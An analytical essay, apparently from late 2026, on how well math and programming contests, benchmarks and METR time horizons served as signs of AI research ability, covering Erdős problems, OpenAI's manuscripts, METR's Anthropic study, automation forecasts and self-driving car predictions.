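An early claim that AI had solved open problems turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

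In February 2026, seven months after the medal, First Proof gave AI systems a week to solve ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, which was a fair summary at the time.

It became outdated within three months. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to disprove it, told eWeek that he was impressed (*OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported results on ten more problems. Experts who read these closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results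 used recent human ideas without proper citation, although OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

The largest claim came on 8 September, when OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down when driven by a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company ran up to 10,000 copies of an unreleased model on all six remaining prize problems, and the Navier–Stokes work took about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the Clay institute called the problem "apparently"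 solved, pending its long review.

The origin of the ideas is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using OpenAI's tools among others. Buckmaster said OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before the pair released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. If the system did benefit from their ideas, the proof would still be far beyond anything in an olympiad, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can work out how to approach a hard problem on its own.

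### One model, 98% and 3%

GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 in the same month that it solved 3% of another set of hard problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes this second set, which Bloom chose from the 652 unsolved problems on his site. It contains 68 problems that he thought were both significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

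Part of the difference comes from Lean. OpenAI's unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof cites a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could therefore solve one of the 68 problems and run out of money before it finished writing the solution in Lean. The 3% is best taken as a low estimate of the share of the problems Astra could solve on paper.

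The rest of the difference is probably because these problems are open, whereas olympiad problems have known solutions. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved.

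By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI (Epoch AI, 2026). Bloom had picked these problems for their difficulty, and none had a known solution in August. It is hard to believe that people would have solved a quarter of them in about two months without AI, though the count alone doesn't prove it. Much of the later progress must have come from larger budgets, newer models or people working with AI, since the fixed-budget run had solved only two.

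### The 722 manuscripts and the checks on them

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result used, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family corresponds to roughly one problem, the model got a publishable result on about 9% of the problems. This rate can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

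OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. These counts are a poor guide to the total number of errors, since most of the manuscripts had been public for only a day.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is correct, provided somebody translated the problem statement properly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the other proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem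 are still too hard for the model.

Experts have worked through the manuscripts slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven that seemed relevant to him, one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

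OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can repeat the results themselves. Whether one agent did the work matters for judging the proxy, because one agent that finds a proof in three hours is much closer to an Olympiad contestant than 10,000 agents that spend millions of dollars.

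### Choosing problems and building theory

The evidence so far mostly concerns one part of research, proving or disproving a statement that someone has already written down. Olympiads test a small version of the same skill. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve attention, invent definitions that make hard problems manageable, and work out how distant fields are connected. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Sutherland similarly distinguishes doing interesting research from solving problems that people feed to a system.

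A system that solves every problem in Bloom's catalogue has still relied on human judgement, because Erdős had a talent for asking questions and Bloom spent years collecting them. The list may also make AI look more capable than it is. Sutherland told Scientific American that experts spend less time on a problem once it gets a reputation for being hard, so some "hard" problems have easy solutions that nobody has looked for.

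There are some signs of AI coming up with things to prove, as well as proving them. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a case in particle physics where GPT-5.2 proposed a new formula and another OpenAI model proved it, although physicists had framed the question. Several mathematicians suspect that the model behind the 722 manuscripts wrote some of its own problems. They think a few are too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can pose new questions, but whether those questions are good depends on what mathematicians do with the answers.

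Fast proofs may even hinder the development of theory. Tao warned in September 2026 that a mere rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the project has reached its potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). Working slowly on a problem often produces methods that remain useful after it is solved, and someone who gets the answer early has less reason to develop them.

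### A poor sign or an early one

If the medal was a poor sign of research ability, then AI won it because contest problems are short, certain to have solutions and easy to practise on, and the skill shouldn't carry over to problems without those advantages. We would expect a long delay before AI produced new mathematics, and progress would probably depend on a quite different method. Events up to February 2026 looked much like this.

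If the medal was a good early sign, then writing a long, correct proof was the hard step, and developers could get from there to research mostly by improving the same kind of model and giving it more time on each problem. New results should then have appeared within a year or two, starting with problems that were already clearly stated, and they appeared after ten months.

The view that the medal was an early sign of research ability has held up much better for proving stated results. The medal was among the best available warnings of what was coming, though it did not mean that AI could already do research in July 2025. The Tier 4 scores from the same month suggested the opposite and were a worse guide. They came from publicly available models, whereas the medal came from an unreleased model with newer training methods.

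One sequence of events can't establish a rule, and the medal may not have caused what followed. The same general advances probably improved both contest scores and research results, with research some months behind. A proxy can work this way, but only while the delay stays similar. Someone who learned in 2021 that AI would win gold in 2025 would still have had to guess how long research results would take to follow.

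Critics can argue that AI has been solving the easy problems among the many that humans neglected. If so, the easy ones will run out, and the share solved from a fixed list such as Bloom's 68 will level off well below 100%. Seventeen solutions by late October don't support this so far, but two months is a short period and the remaining 51 are presumably harder. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a different objection from Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies. He argues that success in mathematics needn't carry over to science in general, because mathematics provides right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, and cancer research doesn't. The bettor's view that nothing fundamental would be left after mathematics is still unproven.

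The two readings still differ about the parts of research that no contest tests. If the medal was an early sign of research ability as a whole, mathematicians should soon be adopting definitions and pursuing research programmes that AI proposed. If it was a sign only of skill at proving things, AI will keep solving problems, but people will still choose most of them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

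## Programming contests as a sign of software and AI research ability

Programming offers AI developers the same advantage as mathematics, because a computer can run a program and check the result. Many forecasters care more about programming than mathematics because AI companies build their models with software, and an AI that could write all of it might speed up the development of its successors. Most people who expect AI to improve very rapidly expect it to happen this way.

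Forecasters can use a contest result to judge a system's AI research ability only by making two inferences, either of which could be wrong. The first is that a system that beats the best student programmers can probably do ordinary software work. The second is that a system that does ordinary software work can probably do AI research, since much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments.

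### Twelve problems out of twelve

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university students. Teams of three share a computer for five hours and write programs to solve a set of puzzles, and the judges run each program on hidden test cases. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the September 2025 finals, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11 and an unreleased model solved the last one. OpenAI said it hadn't trained either model specifically for the contest.

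Forecasters underestimated AI here too. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems, and in mid-2025 the leading models could solve none of the hard ones without tools. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on those hard problems in 2026, and they forecast 14%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released before 2026 began, scored 33%. The experts were wrong about the proxy itself, so neither the wording of the question nor a gap between the proxy and the target explains the error.

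Contest problems differ greatly from the work of programmers. A contest problem comes with a complete description of what the program must do, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Working programmers spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants, then changing code that other people wrote without breaking it. Tests catch only some of the ways this work can go wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI fixes real problems in open-source software, is closer to this work than a contest is, but it also scores answers by running tests. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing fixes by recent AI agents.

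### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on everyday software work in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

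The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the trial was much better evidence against a large speed-up than for any particular slowdown. The participants were also working on code they knew extremely well, so they had the least to gain from help.

METR (2026) then reported on a second trial with AI tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thinks the real speed-up could be much higher, because developers who expected the most help from AI were less willing to join a study that would make them work without it.

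A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether AI saves time, but it needs people who are willing to work without AI on half their tasks. Such people become rarer and less typical as AI improves, so the second trial may be a worse guide to late-2025 AI than the first was to early-2025 AI.

### More code and few more users

Studies that count what developers produce give much larger numbers. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. This doesn't contradict METR's trials, because a developer can submit twice as many changes without doing each job twice as fast. AI makes it worthwhile to fix small faults that nobody would have bothered with before, and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. The count also goes up when a developer has to submit a second change to repair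 the first.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases (published versions of software) by only 30%. They found no corresponding increase in downloads.

A simple calculation shows how the first two figures fit together. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then:

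time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

Developers could therefore publish about 1.3 times as many releases, matching the 30% rise. These shares are invented, and the real reason may be different, but the extra code needn't be bad to produce this result. Developers still have to decide what to build, review it and fix whatever goes wrong. Downloads also depend on how many people are looking for new software, which AI does little to increase.

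AI learned to write a great deal of working code soon after it began to win programming contests, so the contest results weren't misleading about code itself. But anyone who judged AI's usefulness by counting code would have greatly overestimated how much more software people were getting, because the amount of code was only weakly related to the amount of finished software.

### From code to research

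The slow steps may matter less at an AI company, which doesn't need downloads for its research code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree.

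One standard way for economists to model this is to multiply two inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. The exponents here are only an illustration:

research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output doubles, since the cube root of eight is two. If half of the new code is padding, useful code only quadruples and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives an outside estimate from early 2026, also puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The figures agree partly by luck, but they show that eight times as much code is compatible with quite a modest gain in research.

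In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do the research itself. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

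Two papers are a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach to it. Still, this is the most direct test of the second inference, and in both cases the agents had the engineering skill but fell short on other things the judges wanted. Researchers often call the missing part "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

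Anthropic's own index makes AI look more advanced. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An index like this also depends on how it weights the work. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without leading any that determine how good the next model will be.

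### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, new models should improve faster, whether people or AI had the ideas. METR tried to measure this directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and training records, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

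Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to the long extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the blog thezvi. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

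The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), compared with the 1.7 given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who looked only at public models would have had a much weaker case for any acceleration.

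METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but regards that figure as very uncertain. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is about 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without it.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also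 criticised the size, framing and broad answer categories of an earlier Anthropic survey. It had reason to doubt such estimates, since developers in its first trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

These speed-ups are easy to confuse, because people quote all of them as multiples without saying what became faster.

| Evidence | What became faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
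| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Jobs on familiar open-source projects | 0.84 times |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Jobs on open-source projects | 1.2 times |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | One Anthropic researcher's total output | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | The respondents' own work, by their own estimate | 12 times |
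| METR's report, November 2026 | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 times |

METR listed several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so models may have improved less at other tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if AI is about to take over more of the research. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the project and wasn't confident.

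The index relies on checkable tasks, which is a serious weakness when it is used to judge research ability. Like a programming contest, it favours skills that developers can train and score automatically. Part of the measured acceleration could therefore be faster progress on those skills without faster progress in research ability.

METR's findings also distinguish faster research from automated research, which readers tend to combine. The report describes AI as an assistant to human researchers and concludes that it can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). So the pace of research may have doubled even though AI still couldn't do research alone, which is the milestone most forecasting questions describe.

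Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

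Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to appear to be progressing fast. But METR takes no payment for such work, and it also criticised the company, finding that its public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The doubling probably describes the index accurately, but the 80% attributed to AI is much closer to expert judgement.

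### How a time horizon becomes a date

Before METR had any access to Anthropic's data, forecasters used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate research. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the measure. METR combined three sets of tasks, which range from single steps that take a programmer one second to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It timed people on the tasks and used those times as a common scale of difficulty. It then estimated the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. The scale lets forecasters compare models released years apart, which no single benchmark can do for long.

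GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about four minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR then began to run out of tasks that were long enough, and in May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used the trend to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition would be hard to use in a scored question because no company is likely to face that choice.

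The group first chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need. It then estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a model needs to reach that horizon, and forecasts when the leading company will have that much.

The first step is the hardest to defend. The group itself isn't sure which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the last, and their answers lead to very different dates.

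By mid-2026 the group preferred a second method, based on how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. (A third method uses revenue.) The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the speed-up at 2 in mid-2026, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an automated coder at 20. That requires a little over four doublings, so his figures imply an automated coder about 21 months later, in spring 2028. The table changes one of his assumptions at a time.

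| Assumptions | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's figures | 21 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |

The definition of the milestone matters little, since raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. The method therefore avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a time horizon. But it depends heavily on the present speed-up and its growth, which people estimate mostly from staff surveys and educated guesses. Using a starting value of 1.2, close to the result for returning developers in METR's second trial, delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by a year. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's employee surveys, after the group allowed for the unusual strength of Claude Mythos Preview.

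The group can reply that consistent exaggeration distorts an estimated growth rate less than an estimated level. If employees always claim twice the gain they get, the estimated doubling time is still right. This argument fails if growing enthusiasm has led employees to exaggerate more as the models improved, and it doesn't correct a wrong starting value.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within weeks of METR's report. Eli Lifland, as quoted by thezvi, had expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can take over AI research, in about 2030, but his median was now 2027. All the group's forecasters thought such a system would probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

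The superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder because it also has to choose experiments well. Kokotajlo's mid-2026 figures had put the automated coder in 2028, and the new forecast puts the superhuman researcher even earlier. A reader who saw only the dates, and took both milestones to mean "AI that automates AI research", would underestimate how much the forecasts had moved.

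The group said METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. They calculated that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. They had expected benchmark trends to slow down, if they changed at all, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration on the scale METR found at only about 4%.

Three years is a large change to make because of one report with a range of 1.3 to 3, much of whose evidence the public can't see. The change is less surprising in a model where AI speeds up its own development, because a small change in today's speed-up can greatly change the result. But for the same reason, the dates could move back just as far if the next estimate is 1.3. Thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting.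 In February 2026, Kwa's own simple model had given about 2032 as the date for 99% automation of AI research and development.

### Minutes at work and hours on the benchmark

The strongest evidence against these forecasts comes from AI companies' own records of which jobs their models complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the models' general scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

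Naam attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can score, which are tidier than real research. Researchers give vague instructions, work with code that has a history, and often don't know in advance what a correct answer would look like. If he is right, time horizons have the same defect as contest results, although they cover longer tasks.

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the code could do the same task up to ten times as fast. Such a difference would reduce the unexplained gap to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. *AI 2027* had also predicted that performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark.

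A constant gap wouldn't delay an automated coder for long. If horizons double every four months, AI closes a threefold gap in about six months and a 33-fold gap in about 20. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more damaging. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate. But if the slow growth continues, forecasts that extrapolate METR's horizons will be years too early.

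Supporters of the faster forecasts have a better reply: research can speed up a lot while horizons stay short. Suppose a researcher gives AI a job that would take 16 minutes by hand, spends four minutes explaining it and checking the result, and redoes the whole job in the 20% of cases where AI fails. The average time is 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes, so this work goes more than twice as fast. The example assumes that failures are easy to spot and that the researcher can divide the work into small jobs, but it shows that Naam's data and METR's doubling could both be correct. METR's interviews suggest that most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from this kind of assistance.

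The reply works less well for full automation. An automated coder has no researcher to do the jobs it fails. With an 80% success rate and nobody correcting errors, a project that needs ten such jobs in a row would succeed only 11% of the time. An AI that can find and repair its own mistakes would do much better, but data on single jobs can't show how often AIs do this. Short horizons at work are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will replace researchers as soon as 2027, but they are weak evidence against AI already helping them.

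People also disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so spending on staff, data or experiments could still have contributed. METR considered such causes and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, based on evidence that Anthropic has mostly kept private.

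## Self-driving cars: robotaxis in mapped areas and driving anywhere

Forecasts about automated AI research will take years to check, but many of the dates that people forecast for self-driving cars have already passed. In 2017 most forecasters pictured a family car that could take anyone anywhere with nobody at the wheel. Today robotaxis give hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, but only inside areas that their operators have chosen, and nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Whether an old forecast was right often depends on which kind of car the forecaster meant.

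### Levels, limits and remote help

The J3016 standard, from the engineering association SAE International, grades automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or constantly supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and the person can read a book, but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive anywhere a typical person could.

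A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it can handle, which may specify types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. A geofence is the geographic part, a boundary on a digital map that the car won't cross. Level 4 can describe a taxi that works only on dry streets in one suburb or one that covers a whole country in all weather except blizzards, so the label is a poor guide to where a car can go.

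The levels don't have to arrive in order, either. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* has a separate date for each level. Level 4 resolved as available on 20 October 2020, about six months before Level 3, on 15 April 2021. Level 4 probably resolved because Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A company can make Level 4 easier by choosing a small, sunny area, but a Level 3 car has to hand control back safely to someone who may not be paying attention. Level 3 still came sooner than the Metaculus forecasters' final median of October 2022.

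When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request remote assistance. Someone in an operations centre looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still does the steering and braking. The SAE standard distinguishes this from remote driving, where a person controls the car from a distance. A car that receives remote assistance can still be Level 4.

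### Promises, crowds and a long-running scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, has kept a public record of predictions about self-driving cars since 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions that executives made in and around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. In April 2019, as Brooks noted soon afterwards, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year that were reliable enough "that no one needs to pay attention".

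Forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious, though some of their dates also look early. They gave a 35% chance to *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), and the answer was no. Metaculus (2017) asked when half of new American cars would be fully autonomous. The last estimate before forecasting closed in 2020 was December 2031. S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023) later predicted that fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 would have any Level 4 function. For at least the next decade, the company expected mostly geofenced robotaxis and private cars that still needed an attentive driver. This has been a good description of the three years since.

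Brooks had already split "self-driving" into separate events in 2018, and gave each one a date before which he thought it wouldn't happen:

- a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day: 2021
- services of this kind in ten major cities: 2025
- services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities: 2028
- a driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within a restricted area: 2032
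- driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York: 2035.

Brooks expected simple services to reach dozens of cities before any company let riders choose where to get in and out. But Waymo let riders choose almost freely while it was still in three cities. Brooks acknowledged in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032. He didn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars. He puts achievements in a category called "hemming and hawing" if they look like what he predicted but depend on people whom the companies rarely mention.

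A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon, so a strict definition of "driverless" makes every prediction on Brooks's list less likely to fail. In the forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, which calvinfo started, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo had reported only about one disengagement per 10,000 miles in California in 2024. That figure doesn't show how often the cars need remote help, because a disengagement means that a test car left self-driving mode, and a car that asks for remote advice stays in it. The complaint is still fair, because Brooks's 2018 wording was "driverless", nobody drives Waymo's robotaxis, and the SAE standard allows remote assistance at Level 4. The 2032 prediction is therefore better scored as a miss.

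Brooks was more generous about the 50 cities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote staff, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He then declared his prediction correct about 18 months early because he didn't expect Waymo to grow from ten cities to 50 during 2027.

### The Carmack and Atwood bet

In March 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (Atwood, 2022), Carmack wins if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and the passenger only has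 to get in and select a destination.

The bet's two criteria describe different things. Level 5 means driving anywhere, so a car that can't leave its geofence doesn't qualify, however well it drives there. But "passenger use in major cities" describes a taxi service, and Waymo already carries passengers in at least six of the ten largest US cities (Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas). Carmack could claim to have won if the bet didn't mention Level 5. Atwood is ahead because it does, and Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no company even claimed to have reached that level.

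Forecasters are surprisingly optimistic about the stricter event. In September 2025, the Metaculus median for Level 5 was August 2029, which would slightly favour Carmack. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* gave 45% for 2030, even though ordinary consumers in America and Europe must be able to get the car, and a service in a few cities doesn't count. These forecasters may expect very fast progress, or may expect someone to accept a widespread Level 4 service as Level 5.

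### Which forecasts came true

Narrow questions were easier to settle. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. They weren't, and Amazon's Zoox opened its robotaxi service there 16 months later. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022), about taking a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour, also resolved no. Forecasters did very well on Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024). Their median forecast in late 2024 was 4.1 states, and Waymo began 2026 with five cities in four states.

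In the table, a geofenced service with remote assistance counts under the loose reading. The strict reading excludes any human help and, for forecasts about Level 5, any geofence.

| Forecast | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: a million Teslas in 2020 that need no attention | Missed | Missed |
| zavaindar: fully autonomous cars by 2018 (35%) | Didn't happen | Didn't happen |
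| Metaculus: Level 4 commercially available | Happened in October 2020 | Open |
| Metaculus: Level 5 commercially available | Open | Open |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in a major city before 2021 | Missed by three months, if Phoenix's suburbs count | Correct |
| Brooks: not in ten major cities before 2025 | Correct | Correct |
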